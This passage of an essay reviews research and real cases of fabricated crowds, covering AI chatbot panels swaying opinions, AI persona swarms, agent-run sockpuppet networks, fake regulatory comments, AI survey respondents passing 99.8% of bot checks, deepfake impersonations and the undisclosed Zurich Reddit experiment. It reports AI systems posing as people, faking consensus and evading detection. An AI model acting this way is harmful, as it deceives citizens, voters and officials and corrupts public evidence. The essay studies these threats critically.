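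Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, tested how different patterns of agreement among chatbots affect people's opinions. Each of the 127 participants discussed one question of preference and one of fact, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, with three chatbots. For some participants all three chatbots disagreed with them throughout, for others only one did, and for the rest one chatbot disagreed at first and the other two later joined it. On questions of fact, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and most, by up to one standard deviation more than opposition that spread gradually. On questions of preference, the pattern made little difference.

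These figures measure how far people moved in either direction, and the groups did not reliably differ in how far they moved towards the chatbots. Some participants checked the claims and became surer of their original view. Others thought the chatbots sounded scripted, inferred they were acting together, and held firmly to their own view. People who watched the opposition spread ended up more confident than those who faced a single dissenter throughout. But as Lee and Lee point out, growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when nobody has added any information.

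*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agreement among AIs can lead people into error. In the study, 348 people used short profiles to predict things such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or would reoffend within two years. Each person made an initial prediction, saw the advice of one, three or five AIs, and then made a final one. Every AI was right in exactly 70% of the test cases.

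Increasing the number of AIs did not consistently make people rely on them more, but unanimity did. In the income task, people who disagreed with a panel of three switched to its answer 84% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 44% of the time when it split two to one. Much of this switching was sensible, because unanimous panels are right more often. But when the panel was wrong, people who had been right kept their answer only 21% of the time against a unanimous panel, compared with 60% against a split one. The same pattern appeared in the reoffending and dating tasks, and it matches Asch's experiments, where one dissenting voice also made a large difference.

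Unlike the participants in the study by Song and colleagues, some people in this study treated agreement as evidence, and one wrote that the majority "seemed more correct". The tasks may explain the difference, since a prediction about someone's income is either right or wrong, whereas the question of whether to allow self-driving cars depends partly on values.

All these participants knew that they were talking to AIs, whereas a false crowd hides this. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents had to converge on shared descriptions. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AIs, although this reluctance shrank when AIs made up a large share of the group. An AI that passes its agents off as residents would avoid that reluctance, and people would also give those agents the weight as evidence that they deny to a set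 of similar chatbots. So these experiments probably understate what a convincing false crowd can do, at least until people suspect it. They also measured opinions straight after the conversations, so they don't show whether the changes lasted a week.

### Losing the independence of voices

In January 2026 *Science* published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), by 22 researchers including computer scientists, psychologists and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper warns about groups of AI-controlled personas that keep lasting identities, work towards a common goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. Such personas could plant one view in communities that normally disagree, so that it appears to have support on all sides.

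They describe a harm to the independence of people's judgements. Large groups can outperform experts when their members judge separately, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds. People may give too much weight to voices that share one source, as the council might with its ten thousand AI copies, and some will pass the view on, adding real voices to the false ones. *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a press release from the University of British Columbia, where one of the 22 authors works, includes a short version of the argument: "The danger isn't only false content — it's synthetic consensus".

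A fact-checker may find nothing to correct in what a false crowd says, just as with a sockpuppet that makes only true arguments. If the AI system really would make the buses cheaper, the ten accounts the resident saw would be accurate, but she would still be 96% sure when her evidence justifies at most 39%. The operator could have made her equally sure of something false.

Schroeder and colleagues also expect effects on speech and action. They describe personas whose harassment of a politician or journalist looks spontaneous and drives the target out of public life before anyone discovers that the anger was fake. They suggest that agents could work at the edges of social networks, where protest movements often start and where an impostor would be best placed under Granovetter's model.

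According to the article, these harms are likely mainly where platforms reward coordinated posting and do little to establish who is behind it. As a policy essay, it gives good reasons to think false consensus misleads people but does not measure how much.

### What simulated crowds can and can't show

A coordinated campaign usually posts more and reaches more people in addition to using extra accounts, so its success may have little to do with how many people seem to agree. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, August 2026) used a simulation to separate the effect of apparent agreement from that of volume and reach. Groups of 12 AI agents with assigned personalities discussed questions such as whether platforms should label AI-made content. In some trials one hostile account argued for a position, and in others four hostile accounts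 made versions of the same argument. In both setups, every agent saw one hostile post and four ordinary ones in each round after the first.

When exposure was equal, four hostile accounts had no reliable advantage over one. On a scale from −3 to +3, four accounts moved the agents 0.06 points further than one did in the main set of models and 0.04 points less in a set of larger models. Both differences were small enough to be chance. The full experiment had 448 trials, some with no hostile account.

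This is a useful check on the idea that coordination is persuasive in itself, but it does not test a false majority. No agent saw more than one hostile post in five, whereas Asch's students heard everyone else in the room give the same answer. A test that holds exposure fixed also removes part of what a false crowd provides, since the resident's ten endorsements would count as ten exposures.

Exposure may also explain most of the effect in another simulation. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) added AI agents arguing one side of the abortion debate to a population of 200 simulated people. Five or twenty agents had no detectable effect, forty did, and larger numbers had a larger effect. This looks like a threshold in the number of agents, but each additional agent also added posts. When eighty agents posted only in every eighth round,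 the population ended up close to where it would have been without them. In a group of 50, a single agent whose posts reached everyone raised the share holding its view from about 10% to 43%.

Neither result is evidence about people, as Usman and Williamson say of theirs. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, found direct evidence that simulated people change their minds differently from real ones. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views before and after reading Reddit comments, and had six AI models play each person. When the models were given a person's actual starting view, five of the six showed no consistent lean in predicting the final view, though they still made sizeable errors about individuals. When the models had to guess the starting view from traits such as age and personality, all six failed.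 The simulated people also changed their minds more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts, and the models could not predict which comments people would find convincing.

He and colleagues took their simulated people's starting views from real Reddit users. But their simulation ran for fifty rounds, and Pohl and colleagues warn that agents can drift from realistic views over successive rounds, even when they start out accurate.

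Some simulations also prompt the behavior they are meant to test for. In one test from *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a study of preference falsification among AI agents, four in five agents privately opposed a policy. In groups of 10 to 40, between 55% and 65% conformed in public. But the dissenting agents had been given the goal of "fitting in". Asch gave his students no such instruction, and they conformed in 37% of the critical trials.

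## Fabricated crowds: what has been done and what it achieved

Experiments leave out much of what a real campaign faces, such as deadlines, wary officials and well-funded opponents. Some of the best-documented false crowds outside the laboratory consist of comments sent to regulators. Before a US federal agency makes a rule final, it usually has to publish a proposal and accept comments from anyone, which go into a public file called a docket. The agency must consider the arguments in the comments but does not count comments as votes, yet companies have paid for large numbers of them.

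### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and apps. It received a record of more than 22 million comments. In 2021 New York Attorney General Letitia James reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The industry group Broadband for America had spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million of the fakes, or about 50 cents each, according to The Republic's *NY AG*.

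The group hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers, to produce the comments. Fortune (2021) reported that these companies copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed to join the campaign. One company used details that had been stolen in a data breach and posted online. Many of the names therefore belonged to real people, and an official who looked up a few of them would have found nothing wrong.

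Another 7.7 million or so apparently came from a single college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The student, who wanted the FCC to keep the rules, used software to produce about nine-tenths as many comments as the industry on the other side did with $4.2 million.

Journalists found the fraud before prosecutors did. James's findings echo a 2019 investigation by BuzzFeed News, according to its article *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. Three lead generators (Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media) agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered earnings, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. That is slightly more than the industry group had spent. James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded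 that they had not broken New York law, but it criticised them for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's part in the campaign. An organiser who hires a contractor and asks few questions can apparently benefit from fake comments while only the contractor is penalised.

The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017. It had proposed the repeal before anyone commented, so the comments were not the reason it wanted to. The fake comments probably did more to damage the docket as a source of information than to change the decision. The docket held about 4 million genuine comments and 18 million fakes that argued for both sides, so nobody could easily use it to learn what the public thought.

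### Gas heaters in Southern California

A much smaller campaign may have achieved more. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set targets for sales of electric ones. Its staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and expected them to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The agency, which normally gets a handful of comments on an item, received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. The board rejected them 7 to 5.

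Public records later connected the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that sells what it calls AI-powered grassroots advocacy. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation carried by Government Technology, identifies Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, as the person behind the campaign. Klink did not answer questions about who had paid or how much. He is a partner in a lobbying firm that works for the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which openly opposed the rules, but this doesn't establish that the utility paid for the emails.

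The number of fake emails is uncertain. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, agency staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders and five replied. Two said they had sent their emails, and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, which they probably weren't, the true share of unauthorised emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Staff also noticed that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted, and that several messages from different "people" came from the same CiviClick address.

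CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says that the firm contacted more than half a million people from its own database of advocates. If so, about one in 25 of them wrote, and their letters would be organised support rather than fabrications. Either the two people who confirmed their letters or the three who had never heard of theirs may be typical of the 20,000.

It isn't certain that AI played any part either. Early coverage described the comments as AI-generated, but Clevinger has since denied that his firm used its AI tools in this campaign. He confirmed that it sells such tools for personalising messages. Environmental groups doubt him and have asked state and local prosecutors to investigate. When Takemura wrote, in the spring of 2026, no prosecutor had opened a formal investigation.

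The low response rate also affects whether a clerk should check letters at all. In the earlier example, checking was worth the cost once more than 5% of letters were fake. With the same £2 cost and £50 harm, but only three in a hundred checks answered, that threshold rises to 2 / (50 × 0.03), or 133%. Checking letter by letter would then cost more than it saved even if every letter were fake.

Nobody can tell from the outside whether the emails affected the vote. Klink said that CiviClick's platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said it in a sponsored article, where he had every reason to praise the campaign. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which is better evidence, though the agency's spokeswoman could not comment on it. The board was also under other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost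 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any gas ban in court, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost of new appliances. The vote was 7–5, so the emails could have decided it by changing the votes of two members.

The board sent the proposals back to a committee, and the agency had set no date to revisit them by the time of Takemura's article. The doubts about the emails had become public about eight months after the vote.

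Similar emails have turned up elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to constituents who had supposedly written to support a gas pipeline, and learned that those people had sent nothing. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending emails against air-quality rules. Those emails had come through a different firm, Speak4.

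### Accounts run by AI agents

The campaigns in California still needed a consultant, a vendor and a list of names. In 2026 American officials and security researchers described networks that needed much less human work because they relied on AI agents, systems that can operate software and carry out tasks on their own. According to The Indian Express, hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political posts. The operators used Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify, and in most cases had switched off the safeguards against this kind of use.

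The officials and researchers attributed one campaign to the Iranian state, one to the Chinese state and two to private companies in Israel. They spoke anonymously because the officials weren't authorized to discuss the matter publicly, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and posted popular memes and criticism of Republicans. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers between them. That figure doesn't show how many followers were real, how many followed several accounts, or how many read the posts.

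IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, has confirmed much of the story but says it was running a defensive experiment in how people might misuse AI models. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told reporters that the company bought about 10,000 social media accounts and let agents run about 1,000 of them, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. The agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and joined arguments about the Israeli election, some for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some against him. Sellek said that the model chose the topics and wrote the posts, and that the company should have told the platforms about the experiment. A spokesman for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, called it an apparent coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts and said that Meta's automated systems had removed most of them.

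Posting on both sides is consistent with an experiment, but also with an attempt to make an argument angrier. The difference matters for judging IntelEye but hardly at all for the Israelis who replied to the accounts, because even an experiment could only work if the accounts passed for people.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues simulated how such agents behave when nobody directs them. Ten campaign agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag on a small artificial social network with 40 ordinary agents. In one version, each campaign agent knew only the goal, and in another it also knew who its teammates were. In the most organised version, the ten met every five rounds, discussed results and voted on strategy.

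Campaign agents coordinated almost as well when they only knew who their teammates were as when they also held meetings. Reposts of one another's posts made up 82% of their reposts when they had only a common goal, 96% when they knew their teammates, and 94% when they also held meetings. Ordinary agents reposted each campaign post an average of 0.75, 1.02 and 1.19 times in those three versions. They commented no more often, and the audience did not become more varied.

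Each version ran only three times, and the ordinary agents were AIs too, so the figures are weak evidence of how people would respond. The finding about organisation is more useful, because a rival trying to break up such a network by intercepting its instructions might find none. But the campaign agents left a trace, because their posts were much more alike than the ordinary agents' posts were.

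### Defending Nvidia and voting in Michigan

People who hire false crowds often stay hidden even after someone finds the accounts. In Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (November 2026), the Midas Project, which monitors the AI industry, described a network of more than 400 apparent sockpuppets. Since November 2025 the accounts had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit, generally siding with the chip-maker Nvidia. Their main subject was export controls, the American rules on which AI chips companies may sell to China.

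The accounts posed as day traders, a nurse's aide, a data scientist and other everyday users. X listed about 80% of them as based in the United States, but for nearly all of these it warned that the location might be wrong. Dozens of them replied more than 100 times in total to Chris McGuire, a former national security official who argues for tighter limits, and others insulted members of Congress. Six accounts once made the same argument in almost the same words. The network also supported one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests that its operator had several clients.

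The Midas Project traces the accounts to an Israeli influence business that claims to have closed. Nvidia said it had recently learned of them and had tried and failed to find their source. Nobody has shown who paid. A company may benefit from such a network without ordering it, and an ally, investor or contractor looking for business could have had reasons to set it up. The investigation reports no sign that any member of Congress changed position. A hundred replies to one expert over a year is a mild version of the harassment that Schroeder and colleagues warned about.

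Videos can fake local support too. Before the Democratic primary for the US Senate in Michigan in August 2026, at least 36 videos showed people on the street who said they backed Representative Haley Stevens. For-hire accounts, mostly in India, were paid with political money to spread them, and they drew millions of views, according to Myers in *US political money funnels to Indian bots to lure voters*. Stevens lost the primary to Abdul El-Sayed, who won the seat in November. The videos may have gained her votes, since nobody knows how she would have done without them, but not enough to win.

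### False answers in opinion polls

A false crowd can also enter opinion polls. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, describes a program he built that takes online surveys as an invented person. Each invented respondent has an age, education, income, home state and party, and remembers its earlier answers. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard checks for careless or automated respondents.

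Westwood then added a single instruction to favour one party. Without it, 38% of the invented respondents chose the Republican candidate when asked about the 2028 presidential election. That rose to 97% with a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% with a pro-Democratic one. The respondents' stated party affiliations hardly changed. This makes the bias hard to remove, because pollsters often correct a sample by adjusting its balance of Democrats and Republicans, and here that balance would look normal.

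A poll made up entirely of such respondents would look absurd, so Westwood asked how few could change the result of a real one. He took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 false respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 false respondents who all support the trailing candidate would reverse it. Between 55 and 97 would have put the false lead outside the poll's margin of error.

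The computing for one completed questionnaire costs around five cents, so even 97 false respondents would cost less than $5. A careful reader might still discount the result, because the margin of error that polls usually report applies to one candidate's share, and the margin on the gap between two candidates is nearly twice as large.

Averaging polls gives only limited protection. Westwood simulated an attacker who got into five of ten polls and added fewer than 30 false respondents to each poll's sample of 1,500. Thirty false respondents in 1,500 move the gap between candidates by about two points, so corrupting half the polls moves the average by about one. In a close race, that makes a narrow lead look like a tie, and no single poll stands out.

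All of this took place in tests, not in real polls. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey from a link supplied by a researcher is much easier than staying undetected in a commercial panel, the pool of people from which a pollster draws. Panel companies keep each member's history, record the device they use and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can repeat the tests. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood rejected their reply. Their main point is still sound, and Westwood concedes part of it. He writes that an attacker would need to create accounts and have the panel select them, and that polls that recruit by random telephone number or postal address are probably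 immune.

The real price of a false poll is therefore the price of believable panel accounts, which neither side has measured. These accounts presumably cost much more than five cents each, but a buyer needs only a few dozen.

### Views, engagement, opinions and decisions

Reports on influence campaigns often give a large number without explaining what it measures. There are four quite different things it could be.

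| Measure | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Times a post appeared on a screen | Bots count, and so do people who scroll past |
| Engagement | Likes, replies, reposts and new followers | The campaign's own accounts can supply them |
| Opinion | What people think before and after | They might have changed their minds anyway |
| Decision | A vote, a rule or a law | Many other things bear on it |

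We know how many views the Michigan videos got and how many followers the Iranian accounts had. For the Southern California emails, we know the decision that followed, but we have no measurement of anyone's opinion before it. A campaign can do well on one of these measures and achieve nothing on another. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Chinese-linked accounts the analysis firm Graphika studied before the 2026 midterm elections got most of their attention from within their own circles.

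The most careful study of effects on opinions examines an older campaign that people ran by hand. During the 2016 US presidential election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Gregory Eady, Tom Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the election campaign and worked out which of the agency's posts could have appeared in their feeds.

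One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Those who saw the most were strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, and everyone saw far more posts from ordinary news outlets and politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or vote.

This is strong evidence that the Twitter accounts did not directly change many minds. But it does not cover Facebook or Instagram, where the agency was also active, and a survey of this size could miss a shift of a fraction of a point, which is enough to decide a very close election. It also does not cover indirect influence, such as when a reporter quotes a false account as a typical voter and passes its view on to readers who never opened Twitter.

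Intelligence agencies also found no evidence that any foreign adversary succeeded in interfering in the 2024 presidential election, according to unnamed sources who described a classified review in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, September 2026). The sources said that Russia, Iran and China had each run influence campaigns. However, looking for evidence of success is different from surveying voters, and the public cannot see the agencies' methods.

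AI had not obviously changed this by the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to sway voters, but the efforts seemed minimal, and the expected surge around election day did not happen. CNA's experts warned that some operations might surface later. The Democrats also won by a wide margin, as many polls had predicted, so an operation that moved the vote by half a point would not have been noticeable in the result.

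One of the larger operations was Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian campaign. According to the security firm Alethea, in early October it used more than 50 fake accounts, more than 150,000 posts on X and over 1,000 bots to target American, Israeli and French voters at the same time. Nobody has shown that it changed votes in any of the three countries.

Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on openly partisan advertisements made with AI. Viewers could see that a campaign wanted their vote, so these ads were not false crowds, but their much bigger budgets make them a useful comparison. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). A programmer near Dallas remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake", but could not recall anything else about the ads.

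AI has clearly made it easier for influence operations to produce material, but producing more only helps a campaign that can already find readers. In *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that campaigns using AI produced more material, faster. They note that researchers had instead expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that began using AI to write its articles. The site published more, on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old.

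DiResta, who has studied online manipulation for years, reached a similar conclusion a month before the midterms. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) writes that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether they influence public opinion.

The AI developers' own reports can't settle that question. As DiResta describes, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Iranian state propagandists had used its model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. OpenAI reported in October on an Iran-linked operation that had published about 100 articles under invented writers' names since July 2025, most of them about relations between Iran and the United States rather than the midterms. Developers can see what their users ask for and sometimes where the results appear, but not whether readers changed their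 minds. They also can't see campaigns like the agent networks, whose operators ran downloaded models on their own machines.

### Why a docket is easier to sway than an electorate

Fake people cannot vote, so someone who uses them to win an election has to get real people to notice them, believe them and then vote differently. Most voters already lean towards a party and hear from many other sources. In an electorate of 150 million, reversing a three-point lead requires more than two million voters to change sides.

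A campaign aimed at a regulator can skip almost all of this. It only has to change what some of the board's 13 voting members believe about other people's opinions of gas heaters, and it can send the false evidence straight to them. Polls are vulnerable in the same way, because a few dozen false respondents in a sample of 1,600 represent millions of voters, without anyone having to persuade those voters.

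Fabricated participants also have more effect where there are few genuine ones. Twenty thousand posts about a presidential election would go unnoticed among millions, but when a Southern California agency that usually received about five emails got 20,000, it looked like mass opposition. Even if every sender was genuine, they made up only about one in 850 of the district's residents.

Officials have an advantage over voters because they may disregard numbers altogether. The FCC's docket shows that a count can matter little to an agency that has already made up its mind. Elected officials and people who hope for reappointment probably find numbers harder to ignore. An election soon shows whether the polls before it were right, but no such test follows a poll about gas heaters or bus contracts. Westwood points out that there are often few polls on such questions, so a single one can shape what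 the press reports.

Fabricated crowds also benefit from the time it takes to check them. The air district's staff could have asked for more replies, but the board's vote was already scheduled. James's report came four years after the net neutrality comments, when the question for most of the people involved was who should be fined.

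## False persons and stolen identities

One trusted source can be as persuasive as several strangers. Suppose the resident who gave the bus claim a 30% chance of being true hears it from a man who ran the town's buses for thirty years. She thinks he is 20 times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false, so his endorsement raises her estimate to about 90%. It would take seven or eight strangers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, to move her that far. A deceiver could therefore persuade her about as well by faking one bus manager as by inventing eight strangers.

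A faker could pretend to be the manager. He would benefit from the manager's reputation from the first message, but the pretence usually ends when somebody asks the real manager, who will deny it. The faker could instead invent a retired manager from another town. No real person exists to deny the claim, but nobody has a reason to trust the invented manager either, so the faker has to build a record for him, which takes time and usually some real work.

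### Borrowed names

In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. The account contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts, according to the cable's assessment, reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers* (2025). A week after the cable, Goldman (2025) wrote that there was no public evidence that any recipient was deceived. This may be because foreign ministers have staff who can call the State Department to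 check.

The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million to a similar trick in early 2024. Hong Kong police said that an employee received a message, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. He suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. He made 15 transfers before asking head office about them.

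If a call to head office would have cost $10 of the employee's time and almost certainly exposed the fraud, it would have been worth making under the earlier rule for when to check, even if only one such request in 2.5 million is fake. But he probably thought he had already checked, because his doubts went away when he saw the man's face. That was not an independent check, since the impostors had supplied both the request and the people who confirmed it.

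An ordinary person's name can also be useful to a deceiver if that person's history makes the lie more believable. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account under the name Zyon Lewis posted videos falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of sexually assaulting a pupil. The young man in the videos was a fake, probably made with AI, but Lewis is a real person whom Talarico had taught at a San Antonio school. A reporter who checked the name, the school and the dates would have found that they matched.

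In a phone call the next day, Lewis said he was not the man in the video, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). He said Talarico had been a great teacher who never behaved improperly towards him, and guessed that somebody had taken his pictures from Facebook.

By then one of the videos had drawn about 857,000 views in 24 hours, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Several research groups attributed it to a Russian operation they call Storm-1516. X had suspended the account by late on the second day, but IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026) reports that copies were still circulating a week after the denial. A second fake attributed false claims about Sherrod Brown, Ohio's Democratic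 candidate, to a former intern of his, who then had to deny them in public. In both cases, the real person's denial exposed the fraud only to people who heard it.

### When a trusted source repeats the claim

Nearly a day after the Talarico videos appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when asked whether he had faced such an accusation. The AI Overview at the top of Google's search results did too, citing pages that did not mention the matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes these tests, which were run by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. Its author, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's centre for tracking foreign influence campaigns, writes that the chatbots gave the material "the authority of an answer rather than a post".

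A claim can gain authority this way even though the tool adds no evidence. Suppose a voter gives some accusation a 5% chance of being true. An anonymous post with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should raise her estimate to about 7%. Instead, she sees the accusation in an AI tool's answer. She believes that the company checks such things, so that its tool is ten times as likely to repeat a true accusation as a false one, and she raises her estimate to 34%. But if the tool only passed on the post's claim, her estimate should still be about 7%.

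Many people seem to think well of these tools. *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which around 60% of Americans said they read AI search summaries. It also describes a small study in which many participants worried about political bias in the news but thought of chatbots as neutral. A Munich court's preliminary ruling in June 2026 fits how people read Google's AI Overviews. The court held Google liable for false statements in the summaries because the tool had produced new statements and not merely displayed links.

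A faker may not need to target AI tools, and Brandt doubts that Storm-1516 did, but others plainly could. A technology journalist published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating contest that never took place, and within 24 hours leading AI tools were repeating the claim as fact, according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*.

Before the 2026 midterms, ChatGPT told a reporter that a Michigan candidate for Congress had the most detailed published plan on affordability. It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a self-described local news outlet that had published 16 stories, all about that candidate. NPR could not find out who ran the site (*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, 2026). A newspaper normally needs years to win readers' trust, but the Beacon benefited from people's trust in ChatGPT without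 first building a readership of its own.

How often this happens seems to depend on what else the tools can find. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports that four chatbots, asked 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked falsehoods in April 2025, supported the falsehood in only 5% of 416 answers. Links to a network of Kremlin-linked sites appeared almost only when a question was so narrow that no reputable outlet had covered it, a gap researchers call a data void. The Talarico accusation fell into such a gap on its first day, when there was a video but no published denial.

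NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is also fairly reassuring about older falsehoods. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread, and on average the chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search results, though AI summaries in search engines failed more often. But many of the stories had been around for weeks or months, so the test is weak evidence of how chatbots handle a false story on the day it appears. Published corrections don't always help either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about them.

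### Two years as Jia Tan

XZ Utils is a free data compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him improvements.

Russ Cox, a programmer at Google, reconstructed what happened next in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. By May 2022 Collin had accepted four of Tan's changes, and people were complaining that the project moved too slowly. On 19 May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained one version of it. Collin apologised and said that Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role, because his resources were too limited. On 7 June a "Jigar Kumar" wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered, in an email quoted by the security firm Dubex (2024), that he had not lost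 interest but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do.

Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor* quotes an account saying that neither Ens nor Kumar had appeared on the project's mailing list before. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that many people now think the accounts were sockpuppets that their operator dropped once they had served their purpose. The campaign needed very few of them because, on a mailing list with one tired maintainer, two or three impatient strangers could seem to represent users in general.

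Tan eventually became co-maintainer and could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). According to a University of Calgary blog post, Tan contributed about 48,000 lines of code between then and March 2024 and did most of the upkeep. Then Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control of other people's servers.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident while investigating a small delay, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. If he had ignored the delay, the new versions of XZ would probably have reached a very large number of computers. He suspected the software first and only later had reason to suspect Jia Tan. Jia Tan was a false identity, and nobody has publicly established who was behind it.

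### Invented lives on Reddit

On a forum where everyone is anonymous, readers may accept an invented person's life story from its first sentence, so gaining their trust does not always take two years.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some of them, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another AI model first guessed the poster's age, sex and politics from earlier posts so that the argument could be tailored to them.

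Posters on the forum award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that their AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Tailored AI comments earned them about 18% of the time and untailored ones about 17%, against roughly 3% for human comments. They also wrote that no user had voiced a suspicion that the comments came from an AI, though Reddit later said it had detected many of the accounts.

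The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after collecting their data. The moderators made it public in April 2025 and complained to the university, Reddit threatened legal action, and the university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher. People objected to the researchers' methods because no poster had consented and the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The university then announced that the researchers had decided not to publish, so the figures never went through peer review.

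They deserve some caution for other reasons too. People on that forum had asked others to argue with them. A delta records only what someone said that day, and we don't know what they thought a month later. The draft also did not compare replies with and without a false life story, so even if the 18% is right, we can't tell how much of the persuasion came from the invented survivor and how much from a well-put argument that an honest AI could also have made.

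### False identities that nobody asked for

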